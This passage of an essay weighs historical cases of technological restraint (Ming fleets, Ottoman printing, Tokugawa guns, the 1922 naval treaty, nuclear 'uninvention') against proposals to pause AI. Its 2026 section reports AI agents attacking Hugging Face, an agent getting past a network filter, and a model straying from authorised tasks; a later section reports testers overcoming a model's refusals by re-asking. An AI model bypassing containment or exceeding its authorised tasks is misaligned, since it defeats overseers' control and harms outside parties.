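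One detail of the Ming case favours opponents of a pause. The voyages had stopped and resumed before, and nobody seems to have decided that the seventh should be the last. They never resumed because the people who wanted them had died or lost power. Anyone who proposes a temporary pause should therefore say who will end it and when. This is a smaller worry for AI than for the fleets, since AI companies would press to resume.

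### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, cites the Middle East's ban on the printing press as a warning. At a conference in Abu Dhabi on 28 November 2023, he said that the region banned the press for two hundred years from 1515, while the rest of the world adopted it (Hetzner, 2023, *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). By his account, calligraphers asked the sultan to protect their jobs, and religious scholars warned that people would print false copies of the Quran. The sultan's advisers didn't know what the machine would do, so they told him to ban it, watch what happened to other societies and then reconsider. Al Olama compared these reasons with today's fears about jobs, misinformation and the unknown. In another speech, he said of the ban, "Today we are still paying the price", according to a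 summary by IMD, a Swiss business school.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has also made this comparison several times. He discussed the Ottoman ban on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press* (2024). According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said at a Paris trade fair in June 2026 that the Catholic Church and the Ottomans had tried to resist printing, and he called people who would block open AI models "medieval obscurantist". TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he applied the comparison to an American decision to keep two of Anthropic's models from foreigners. He repeated the point in a speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). LeCun is mainly concerned with who may use AI, so his comparison applies more to restricting access to existing models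 than to slowing the development of new ones.

Suleyman cites the same supposed ban, which probably never happened. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to early modern Europe. Ottoman writers took it up in the nineteenth century, and historians made it standard in the twentieth. Schwartz thinks European scholars used the supposed edict against printing to explain why the Ottomans seemed inferior (summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). If there was no ban, the calligraphers' meeting with the sultan presumably never happened either.

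The Turks were somewhat reluctant to print. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes an early European report that they wouldn't use printing because they thought their sacred books would no longer be scripture if printed. According to the same report, they refused public clocks for fear of weakening the muezzins, who called people to prayer. The report is an outsider's account and describes an attitude rather than a law.

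The events after the sultan permitted printing in 1727 are better evidence. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, the sultan listed as many as ten benefits of printing in his decree and expected books to become numerous. But Ibrahim Müteferrika's press published only seventeen titles before it closed in the 1740s. If a ban had been holding back readers who wanted printed books, we would expect more to have appeared once the government encouraged printing. Weak demand explains the small number of titles better than a ban does.

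Al Olama's dates are also a problem. The mathematicians who founded algebra worked in Baghdad in the ninth century, some six hundred years before Gutenberg, and the Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258. The Ottomans of 1515 were still expanding and had quickly adopted cannon and handguns. They besieged Vienna as late as 1683, so although printing might have helped Ottoman science and schooling, 168 years without it had not made the empire weak.

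England is evidence against the comparison, because it restricted printing and was still the first country to industrialise. For most of the period between 1586 and 1695, the law confined English presses to London, Oxford and Cambridge, and later York, and officials had to license books before they were printed. McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025) describes Ali Ekber Cinar's research on how this regulation worked. Cinar draws a milder lesson for AI, that many kinds of people need to help shape the rules if those rules are to avoid monopoly and censorship. Al Olama might well agree. He told Al-Monitor (2023) that governments must not ignore AI's dangers, and his objection was to regulating everything with AI in its name.

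### Costs that come late

Even without the supposed bans, history gives the warning some support. China in 1840 and Japan in 1853 each faced a foreign navy it could not defeat, and each had to sign treaties on the foreigners' terms. Neither had suffered much from its weakness until then. A government that is behind its rivals may see no sign of trouble for generations, because its weapons are good enough for every enemy it meets, and then suffer all the consequences within a few years. This makes restraint hard to judge from experience. A shogun in 1800, for example, would have had good reason to think Japan's arrangement was working.

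India's example suggests that societies suffered from missing the industrial revolution rather than from giving up weapons. Indian rulers never gave up guns. Mysore fired iron-cased rockets at British troops, and the Marathas had artillery that impressed the future Duke of Wellington when he fought them in 1803. Britain still conquered most of the subcontinent, while Japan, which had neglected its guns for a century and a half, remained independent. Keeping up with one weapon clearly didn't guarantee safety, though one case of each kind is too few to show that neglecting guns is safer.

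A country that renounced AI might suffer for it much sooner. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, argue that the United States and China are in an "indefinite" race, with no finish line, in which it matters who is ahead at every moment. They compare it to two hikers who meet a bear, each of whom only has to outrun the other. They fear that China's leaders might see even a brief period of equality as their best chance to take Taiwan, and act before it passed. They still allow that overwhelming safety concerns could justify a pause.

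Their argument is stronger than the Ming story because it needs only a short lag to do harm. According to Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Sacks has put China three to six months behind. If only American companies stopped for six months, and Chinese companies kept up their pace without new American models to learn from, China would end up between level and three months ahead. If both countries then advanced at equal speed, China's lead would stay at three months at most. It would become a lasting defeat only if the leader could use a small lead to build a larger one, for instance by having its AI speed up research. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the common assumption that whoever finishes first wins for good. Prasad and Welch also say that positions in an indefinite race can be reversed. That makes a short pause less frightening, but it doesn't answer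 their worry about Taiwan.

The kind of AI work that stops also matters. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that both governments care too much about leading in breakthroughs, and that how widely industries use them may matter more in the long run. On this view, a country could slow work on its most advanced models and lose little if its factories, hospitals and offices kept learning to use the existing ones. Huang Ping, the policy scholar whose essay Sinification translated, likewise thinks China should aim for rough parity with America and doesn't need to crush it.

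A country can also weaken itself by racing. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that empires seldom fall to challengers and are more often worn out by the expense of ruling. They think a great power can manage two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. The Chinese website Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) summarises the essay. In 2024 the American government spent about $881 billion on interest and $874 billion on defence. Ming finance officials also had many other bills to pay, so they may have been sensible to want to save money on the fleets.

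### What Japan gained and lost

Japan had more than two centuries of peace before the shock of 1853, a large benefit to weigh against the harm that followed. No large battle was fought on its soil after the Shimabara rebellion ended in 1638. By contrast, Japan's wars before 1600 had lasted for over a century, and the Thirty Years' War, still going on in Germany in 1638, killed several million people.

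Falling behind did Japan substantial harm. Under treaties the shogunate signed in 1858, foreigners in Japan answered to their own consuls instead of Japanese courts, and Japan lost the right to set its own tariffs. Japan ended the consuls' jurisdiction only in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Western warships shelled Kagoshima in 1863 and Shimonoseki in 1864. The civil war that followed the fall of the shogunate killed roughly 8,000 people.

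Japan rearmed quickly. The Saga domain had begun casting iron cannon with the help of a Dutch manual before Perry arrived, which was possible because the shogunate had always let the Dutch trade at Nagasaki. By 1880 the army had a rifle of Japanese design. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. By 1910, less than sixty years after Perry forced it to open its ports, it had an empire that included Taiwan and Korea, and its neighbours had suffered terribly.

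Japan's peace came mainly from unification, though the gun controls probably made it a little safer. They probably also slowed rearmament a little, but they were not the reason Perry outgunned Japan. His steamships had guns that fired explosive shells, and Japan's workshops would have been making matchlocks even if they had kept up their output of the 1660s. On balance, the controls seem to have been good for Japan.

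Attempts to catch up can fail. Like Japan, China began building modern arsenals and buying foreign warships in the 1860s, but Japan still defeated it thirty years later. Japan was also lucky in its opponents. Perry came with four ships and wanted a treaty, the Western powers were more interested in trade than in conquest, and their merchants were happy to sell rifles to anyone who could pay. To catch up, a country that had fallen well behind in AI would need a rival that was just as patient and as willing to sell it the technology.

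## Whether restraint needs a closed country and a single ruler

For two centuries nobody could punish Japan for letting its guns go out of date. AI companies and their governments do face rivals, so Watt's objection to Perrin also applies to anyone who cites Japan about AI: a closed country at peace can't show whether rivals could hold back. Social scientists have since developed theories of how competition drives technology, which mostly support Watt but differ in how much room they leave for choice.

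### How competition limits choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later worked on AI governance at Google DeepMind, proposed the most general of these theories in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*. Determinism is the view that technology develops along its own course and society follows. Scholars mostly use the word as a criticism, but Dafoe thought the view was partly right, depending on the scale. People choose which machines to use in a single town or decade, but their choices matter less over centuries and across continents, because rivals conquer or outgrow societies that decline useful technology, or frighten them into adopting it.

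He called this "military-economic adaptationism", a process similar to natural selection. Societies adopt different technologies, some of which bring wealth or strength in war, and competition removes or converts the societies without them. The survivors end up with similar technologies whatever they prefer. Where competition is weak, a society can keep an unusual preference for a long time.

Dafoe uses Tokugawa Japan as an example of this freedom. If his point is that Japan gave up the gun, the example has the same faults as Perrin's history. But the corrected history fits the theory at least as well. It is no surprise that gunmaking shrank when nobody was fighting, so we don't have to explain why a country would want to reject a useful weapon.

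The case is still a weak test of the theory, because the theory predicts only that a society without serious rivals is free to choose, not what it will choose. It would also have been consistent with Sakai's smiths continuing to make 2,500 guns a year until Perry came. Refuting it would require examples of societies that faced strong competition, declined something useful and came to no harm.

Milner and Solstad offer broader evidence in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to pass policies that speed up the adoption of technology, most of which comes from abroad. They find that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when a few states held most of it. This supports Dafoe's theory and suggests that much of the pressure to adopt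 technology comes from fear, before anyone is conquered. But the finding is about the speed of adoption, and many people who worry about AI are asking only for a slower pace.

Ming China helps separate the effect of a single ruler from the effect of having no rivals. It had a single ruler at a time, who faced dangerous enemies on land but none on the ocean. The court let the treasure fleets rot and kept its guns. The Yongle emperor, who sent out the fleets, also created a firearms corps that fought the Mongols, and his successors kept it. So having a single ruler was not enough to make the Ming give up a weapon they needed against an enemy.

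Japan's closure may also have mattered less than the behaviour of its neighbours. In the two centuries before Japan invaded Korea in 1592, China fought only one war against another East Asian state, in Vietnam. After the Japanese withdrew in 1598, China and Japan did not go to war again until 1894. East Asian governments competed mostly for trade and rank. The Tokugawa tried to make Japan, rather than China, the centre of a circle of tribute-paying partners, and the Japanese learned Chinese techniques to make goods they had been importing. This competition pushed Japan to adopt some technologies but did little to improve its guns.

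### Hoffman's tournament

Philip Hoffman, an economic historian, asks in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) why Europeans got so far ahead with gunpowder when the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and Indians also had it early. He answers with a model in which rulers fight repeatedly, as in a tournament, for a prize such as land, trade or glory.

In a single round, two rulers first decide whether to enter, which means paying a fixed cost for things like a tax system and an army. Each then decides how much to spend on fighting. A ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total fighting strength. If the prize is worth *P*, strength costs both rulers the same, and they spend *x* and *y*, the first expects

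*P* · *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

A ruler does best when one more unit of spending raises his expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when *P* · *y* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1. Since the rulers are alike, *x* and *y* are equal, and each spends a quarter of the prize. If the prize is worth 100, each spends 25, wins half the time and expects to gain 25 before the fixed cost. War is worthwhile for both only if the fixed cost is below 25.

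The result changes when one ruler has to pay more for the same strength, perhaps because he is bad at collecting taxes.

| Weaker ruler's cost of strength | Each ruler spends | Weaker expects to gain | Stronger expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the stronger ruler's | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Twice as much | 22 | 11 | 44 |
| Four times as much | 16 | 4 | 64 |

With a fixed cost of 10, the first two pairs of rulers fight. In the last row, the weaker ruler would be worse off if he entered, so he stays out and the stronger one takes the prize without a war.

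In Hoffman's model, spending also improves weapons, because each unit of effort is another chance to find a better gun or a better way to use it. Rulers then copy the winner's improvements before the next round. Fast progress therefore needs frequent wars over a valuable prize, with heavy spending on gunpowder in particular. Hoffman thinks western Europe had this combination for centuries. China often lacked it, because it was usually united and because early guns were of limited use against mounted nomads.

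In Hoffman's tournament model, weapons stop improving in a country at peace because nobody spends on war or learns from it. He applies this to Japan, where the warring lords made rapid progress with guns until unification ended the wars. Japan kept its guns afterward, which is consistent with the model. The model also fits Morillo's explanation and the neglect of the flintlock, and it explains why progress stopped without relying on the samurai's feelings about swords.

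The shogunate's rules for the lords also make sense in these terms, because they gave the lords more to lose by fighting. The shogun also took away the reward for it. A lord who wanted more land could no longer seize his neighbour's and had to please the shogun, who could enlarge, move or confiscate a domain.

AI companies resemble Hoffman's European rulers more than Japan's lords. They are closely matched, the prize is enormous, and they learn from each round of spending how to do the next one better. In the table, rivals spend most when they are equal, so a company or country with a large lead should find it easier to slow down. But the model leaves out the possibility that the contest ends in disaster for both sides. Japan's example is not reassuring either, since its tournament ended when one competitor won and ruled the others.

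### Weapons and prosperity

In a 2026 working paper, Samuel Lee, Ilari Paasivirta and Alexander Zentefis present a theory in which peace depends less on who rules than on what people have to lose. The abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026). Deadlier weapons discourage people from fighting, but they also kill more people in the fights that still happen. In a district with 100 armed fights a year, one in ten of which ends in a death, weapons twice as deadly would save lives only if they cut the number of fights below 50.

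Whether weapons deter violence depends partly on wealth. People with a good farm or business have a future to protect, so the danger deters them, and peace then encourages them to invest more. People with poor prospects are harder to deter. As more of them die young, the others see less point in planning ahead, which makes violence easier to start. The type of weapon also matters, as City Journal's *When Do Weapons Make Things Worse?* (2026) explains. A weapon that ends a fight before the other side can respond weakens deterrence. In this theory, it also matters whether a weapon lets a small group hold off a larger one.

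The three economists count Tokugawa Japan as a success because its institutions contained firearms and the country had two centuries of peace and growth. In City Journal's account of the paper, firearms were common in Japan throughout, which agrees with the archives and which most writers on the subject have missed. The two centuries of growth are less certain, since much of the growth came in the seventeenth century. Famine in the 1780s killed several hundred thousand people, and there were riots in Edo, but no lord rebelled. If prosperity had been the main reason the lords kept the peace, that decade should have been far more dangerous for the shogunate. The shogun's power over the lords seems a better explanation, and peace probably caused much of the growth.

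City Journal's reviewer thinks it fair to criticise the paper as theory and anecdote that offer little hard proof. The paper still raises a useful point about AI. The United States and China are both rich and have a lot to lose, which should make them cautious. But if one of them expected AI to let it disable the other's defences before the other could respond, wealth would be much weaker protection.

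### One choice in three games

A small example shows the difference a single ruler makes. Two players each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous technology or race to build it. The table gives invented payoffs for the first player, where higher is better, and the second player faces the same payoffs.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | One ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
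| First races, second holds back | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| First holds back, second races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. A player who races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back gives little assurance, because each player would gain by breaking it.

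The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. It differs from the first game only in that racing alone brings 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the racer also risks an accident. Each player now does best by doing what they expect the other to do. If *p* is the chance that the other player holds back, holding back brings 3*p* on average and racing brings 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Grace's game was a stag hunt when the chance of disaster was in the middle of its range.

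Chassang and Padro i Miquel, in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, distinguish predatory attackers, who want to profit from a peaceful neighbour, from pre-emptive attackers, who fear being attacked first. The prisoner's dilemma contains both motives, but the stag hunt contains only the pre-emptive one. The two economists find that weapons always deter when both sides understand the situation in the same way. When the sides may assess it differently, larger stocks of weapons can make peace either easier or harder to keep. Secrecy about AI training could be harmful for the same reason, since a government that can't see what its rival is doing may race out of fear.

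The third game is the prisoner's dilemma with a ruler who takes 2 from anyone who races. Racing alone now brings 2, less than the 3 each player gets when both hold back. Racing against another racer brings −1, less than the 0 for holding back. Each player therefore holds back without having to trust the other.

Japan's lords were in this third game after 1615, when Ieyasu destroyed the last family able to challenge him. A lord didn't need to believe that his neighbour was peaceful, because the shogun would punish whichever of them rearmed. The shogun was not one of the players. He kept his own guns, and nobody in Japan could punish him.

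A ruler also has to catch those who race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, so the average penalty for racing must be more than 1. If officials catch only one racer in ten, the penalty for those caught must be more than 10. The shogunate could not watch villages closely, which may be why the order of 1610 threatened whole villages.

Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a ruler if they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each player holds back until the other is caught racing, then races in every later round, and that each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. A player who is caught cheating at once gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one, so cheating leaves that player worse off on average. A player gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for at least eleven rounds.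 Restraint therefore depends heavily on detection and on the chance of further rounds. If one side can win outright by cheating once, there may be no later rounds in which to punish it.

### AI companies, rival states and the world market

AI competition happens at two levels. Companies compete inside a country whose government could put them all in the third game by passing a law. Governments also compete with each other, and nobody can punish both. People who say that nobody can slow AI often treat these two levels as one. The American government could stop its own companies from racing each other, but it hesitates largely because Chinese companies would be free to continue.

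A single country's law may also push AI work elsewhere. Researchers can take jobs abroad, investors can fund foreign companies, and customers can buy AI services over the internet. Suppose American companies do 60 per cent of the most advanced AI work and the United States bans it. If a third of that work moves abroad and the rest stops, the world total falls from 100 to 60, but the amount outside the United States rises from 40 to 60. The ban would slow AI overall but speed it up in the countries that Americans worry about most.

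Something like this happened on a smaller scale in Japan when some of the Nagahama gunsmiths left for Sakai. But they were still inside the country, so officials could eventually deal with them. In 1621 the shogunate also forbade Dutch and English merchants to take Japanese weapons or soldiers overseas, where there was a market for both. In 1635 it forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, so a Sakai gunsmith who lost his orders could not move to Manila. Few people who want AI restrained would accept a ban on researchers leaving the country.

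Stem cell research shows how quickly modern scientists and money can move. In 2001, while the American government was deciding whether to pay for work on human embryonic stem cells, Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in San Francisco, left for Cambridge in England, where the rules were more permissive. In 2004 California's voters approved three billion dollars of state money for research that the federal government had barely funded. We can't tell from one scientist and one state how much of the work a full ban would have moved.

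The world market also gives governments some ways to control AI. Makers of the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and most of those chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. A rule about these suppliers can affect developers in countries that never agreed to it. The government of a large market can also bar companies from selling models that break its rules. These controls weaken as other countries learn to make the equipment. The shogun had nothing like them, though his interest in a few gunmaking towns came from the same idea of controlling a product through its few suppliers.

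### The pauses and refusals of 2026

Companies slowed some of their work in 2026 without a ruler forcing them to. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

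After an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said in September that it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

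If AI companies were in a strict prisoner's dilemma, none of them would pause alone. These pauses suggest that racing has become less attractive, at least to a company whose own models are breaking into other people's computers, which is closer to the stag hunt. But such a company also has lawsuits, regulators and its own security to worry about, so it would have reason to stop for a few weeks even if it cared nothing for the wider danger. Most of the pauses were short or covered only part of the work. Although they are good evidence that a company has some room to hold back despite competition, they are weak evidence that it would let its rivals overtake it.

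Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He was willing to hold back one model but didn't want a rule for everyone. Other executives supported calls for a coordinated slower pace, though their companies had not yet accepted a binding limit.

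The governments also gave mixed signals. On 25 September the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). They planned the next exchange for November at the latest. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". President Trump said the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and soon afterwards promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

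The value of the dialogue depends on whether the two governments are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, talking can make each side more confident that the other will hold back, and an incident channel could keep either from mistaking an accident for an attack. In a prisoner's dilemma, talking changes nothing unless it leads to inspections and penalties. The September agreement set no limit on AI development, so it isn't yet evidence of whether either government would keep to one.

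### Could an agreement replace the shogun?

In a reply to Watt, lupusyonderboy said the Earth is a closed system too. If so, an agreement among all the countries with advanced AI would leave nowhere else for the work to go. On this view, the members need only reproduce what the shogunate did in Japan, where it watched all the lords and made rearming too risky to be worthwhile.

Monitoring may be the easier half of the problem, because large AI training runs use tens of thousands of chips in buildings that consume as much power as a city. Governments could register the chips, inspect the data centres and track electricity use. But as the critic of Amodei's SALT comparison pointed out, it would still be hard to tell from outside what the chips were doing. Inspectors would therefore need access to the buildings and probably to some of the software.

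But nobody could then punish a great power that cheated. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto a response there. The shogun gained his authority over the lords by winning the battle of Sekigahara, a victory most of them had not wanted. Very few people would choose to create a world government by war, and hardly anyone expects the United States and China to hand their armies to one voluntarily. Kopel's objection about Japan also applies, because a world authority strong enough to enforce the rule could also abuse its power, and its subjects would have no other country to flee to.

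The members might instead punish each other by resuming the race. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked this way. The United States and Britain agreed to limit their battleships to 525,000 tons each, and Japan to 315,000, and all three stopped building new ones for years. They were serious rivals with no ruler above them. The treaty was possible partly because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so each navy would have had time to respond to cheating. The navies put more effort into cruisers and aircraft carriers. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

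The naval treaty is a better precedent for an AI agreement than Tokugawa Japan. It shows that strong states can restrain a useful weapon for well over a decade while they remain rivals, which counts against any version of Dafoe's theory that leaves them no choice. It also shows that such restraint depends heavily on each side continuing to want it. An AI treaty would leave less time to respond to cheating, since a government might gain a dangerous lead in months, and the cheating could take place inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

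### What would settle the matter

More research on Japan is unlikely to settle whether rivals can restrain AI. A better historical test would list useful military technologies and sort them by whether active rivals had them, before checking which ones governments had restrained. If restraint were nearly as common among rivals as under a single ruler, the objection that Japan was at peace would be much weaker.

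For AI, the most important unknown is whether a small lead can grow into a decisive one. If a country that is six months behind can still catch up, its government can risk signing an agreement and responding only if the other side cheats. But if six months would decide the contest, even good inspections might reveal cheating too late for a response. Researchers could learn something about this by measuring how much AI speeds up the development of its successors and how quickly followers reproduce a leader's results.

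An actual agreement would be more convincing than either kind of study. The United States and China could start by limiting one kind of training run that both would otherwise want to do, with inspectors from each country in the other's data centres. If both kept to the limit for several years, including a period when one was behind and could have gained by cheating, it would be hard to argue that only a single ruler can restrain rivals.

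## Whether AI can be withdrawn once it can be copied

An agreement to limit training runs would cover AI systems that nobody has built yet, but not the ones people already use. Arguments from Japan's guns and China's fleets often fail to distinguish between stopping the next version of a technology and withdrawing the existing one, though a government may be able to do only the former. The shogunate, for example, cut gunmaking but left a great many guns in use. The Ming court did not have to withdraw its fleet, because wooden ships rot if nobody repairs them.

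### Copying a gun and copying a model

A second matchlock took about as much iron and labour as the first, and a trained smith had to make it. With AI, nearly all the expense comes before the first copy exists. Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has them can copy and run it. A trillion weights stored at half a byte each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A fast office connection of one gigabit a second would transfer them in just over an hour, and the person copying them needn't know how to train a model.

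Running the copy costs more than making it, since a model that large needs a server with several expensive chips. But smaller models improve quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, found in August 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from no more than a year earlier (*Open-weight models*).

A company that keeps a model's weights to itself can easily withdraw the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 by changing its own service. Users complained so much that OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, but removing it had posed no technical difficulty.

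An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The developer then permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards on copies already downloaded or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute. Users can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times.

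Meta kept its model Muse Spark closed from April 2026 and later released an open-weight version, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. Meta could have delayed that release by another year, but it can't undo it now. Theft can have the same effect. Toyama (2019), in *Bring on the Technology Bans*, gives the example of hacking tools that thieves took from the US National Security Agency and shared online. Toyama, who studies the social effects of digital technology, thinks such technology is harder to take back than nuclear weapons because it is so easy to share. He still favours bans and moratoriums, which makes sense if they come before anyone has shared the technology.

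A government could reduce the use of a published model by forbidding cloud companies to host it and businesses to use it. Most would obey, but the people who kept using it would include those with the worst motives. A ban would therefore work better against harms that need many users than against harms one person can cause. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Getting the fixes to users faster would help more than banning GLM-5.3, because a criminal who already had a copy could keep using it.

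### The argument that the bomb could be uninvented

Most people who say that a technology can't be taken back are thinking of knowledge rather than copies. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) questioned this claim even for nuclear weapons. They argued that making a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on by practice and have not fully written down, like riding a bicycle. This skill would be lost when the people who have it die, even though nuclear physics textbooks would survive disarmament. If design and production stopped for about two generations, anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to go through something like the original invention.

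They had three kinds of evidence, which *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) sets out in detail. The first was the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By April 1943 physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb well enough to teach it in five lectures. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, had guessed in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Much of their work was on practical problems, such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and how to set them off at many points at once.

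The second was a set of interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories. They said that even their best computer programs left out some of the physics, and that they called a prediction of a bomb's power "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One interviewee had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. By one count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. The interviewees had an interest in making these claims, as MacKenzie acknowledges, because many of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests.

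The third was the record of attempts to copy the American bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram of the design used at Nagasaki. Soviet scientists still took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and they wrote a working manual from memory, but the British copy took five years.

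The copying record is the weakest of the three as evidence about skill, because both countries also had to build an industry to make plutonium. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept in their 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that this took a massive effort in the war-damaged Soviet Union. Other countries' first tests also seem to have worked, which is surprising if success depends heavily on skills that only the Americans had. The exception was North Korea's disappointing first test in 2006.

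An American experiment of the 1960s also counts against a strong version of the argument. According to the magazine Nautilus, the Livermore weapons laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public information. They produced a credible design in under three years. But the laboratory didn't ask them to build it, and most of the problems at Los Alamos had come up during construction.

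MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their argument in three ways. Anyone rebuilding the bomb would know that it is possible and roughly how difficult it is. They could borrow skills from nuclear power stations and conventional weapons makers. There might also be a simpler way to make a crude bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore claimed only that rebuilding would be slower and harder than people assume.

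In the 2000s the United States wanted to refurbish some of its warheads and needed a material called Fogbank, which it had last made in 1989. Most of the people who had made it were gone, and the records were poor. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product didn't work because modern purification removed an impurity the original makers had unknowingly relied on. Solving the problem took several years and tens of millions of dollars. So a country that still had its weapons laboratories and large budgets lost part of the skill needed to make its warheads in less than twenty years, and then recovered it.

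Decline can also stop partway. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) uses a distinction between weak decline, when people stop making or using a technology but the equipment, skills and institutions remain, and strong decline, when these have decayed too. The American nuclear weapons complex was in weak decline in the 1990s, losing funding, recruits and political attention until the government acted to rebuild it. Ritchie adds that no process can guarantee permanent disarmament, since a determined state could probably rebuild whatever the cost. In these terms, the shogunate's stipends kept Japanese gunmaking in weak decline, while the building of Chinese treasure ships went into strong decline.

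### What AI developers would have to forget

Existing AI models can't be uninvented through the loss of the skill used to train them, because the copies would run as well as before. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, which it still had to build, whereas someone who downloads open weights already has the working model. To lose a model, people would have to delete every copy or lose the chips and software that run it.

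The ability to train new models could be lost more easily than models that have already been copied, because training a very large model takes skill that is hard to write down. In 2022 Susan Zhang and colleagues at Meta described how they had trained a model called OPT-175B over about two months. Hardware failures forced them to restart by hand at least 35 times, and when training became unstable they often had to guess at the remedy. If the few companies that train the largest models stopped for ten years, they would lose some of this skill.

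But Zhang and her colleagues also published their logbook, including their mistakes and repairs. Bomb designers kept that sort of knowledge in their heads or locked away. Open-weight developers often publish code and technical reports alongside their models, which leaves less for a later team to rediscover. The skills are also much more widespread. America had a few dozen good bomb designers, while many thousands of people in universities and companies train smaller models. The qualification about borrowing skills from related fields therefore applies much more strongly to AI.

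Surviving models would make relearning easier too. A stored warhead can't provide instructions for building another, whereas a language model can write training code and help debug it. Developers can also train a new model on an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. Uninventing AI, even in MacKenzie and Spinardi's qualified sense, would probably require stopping most machine-learning research for decades and destroying the published models. Nobody who wants a slower pace is asking for that, and I don't expect any government to try.

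### The chip chokepoint

Stopping the next model is more practical than withdrawing one that has already been copied, because training the most capable models takes more than knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon besides the will to have one, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money and an institution able to run a huge construction project. A frontier AI developer needs similar things, with advanced chips in place of uranium.

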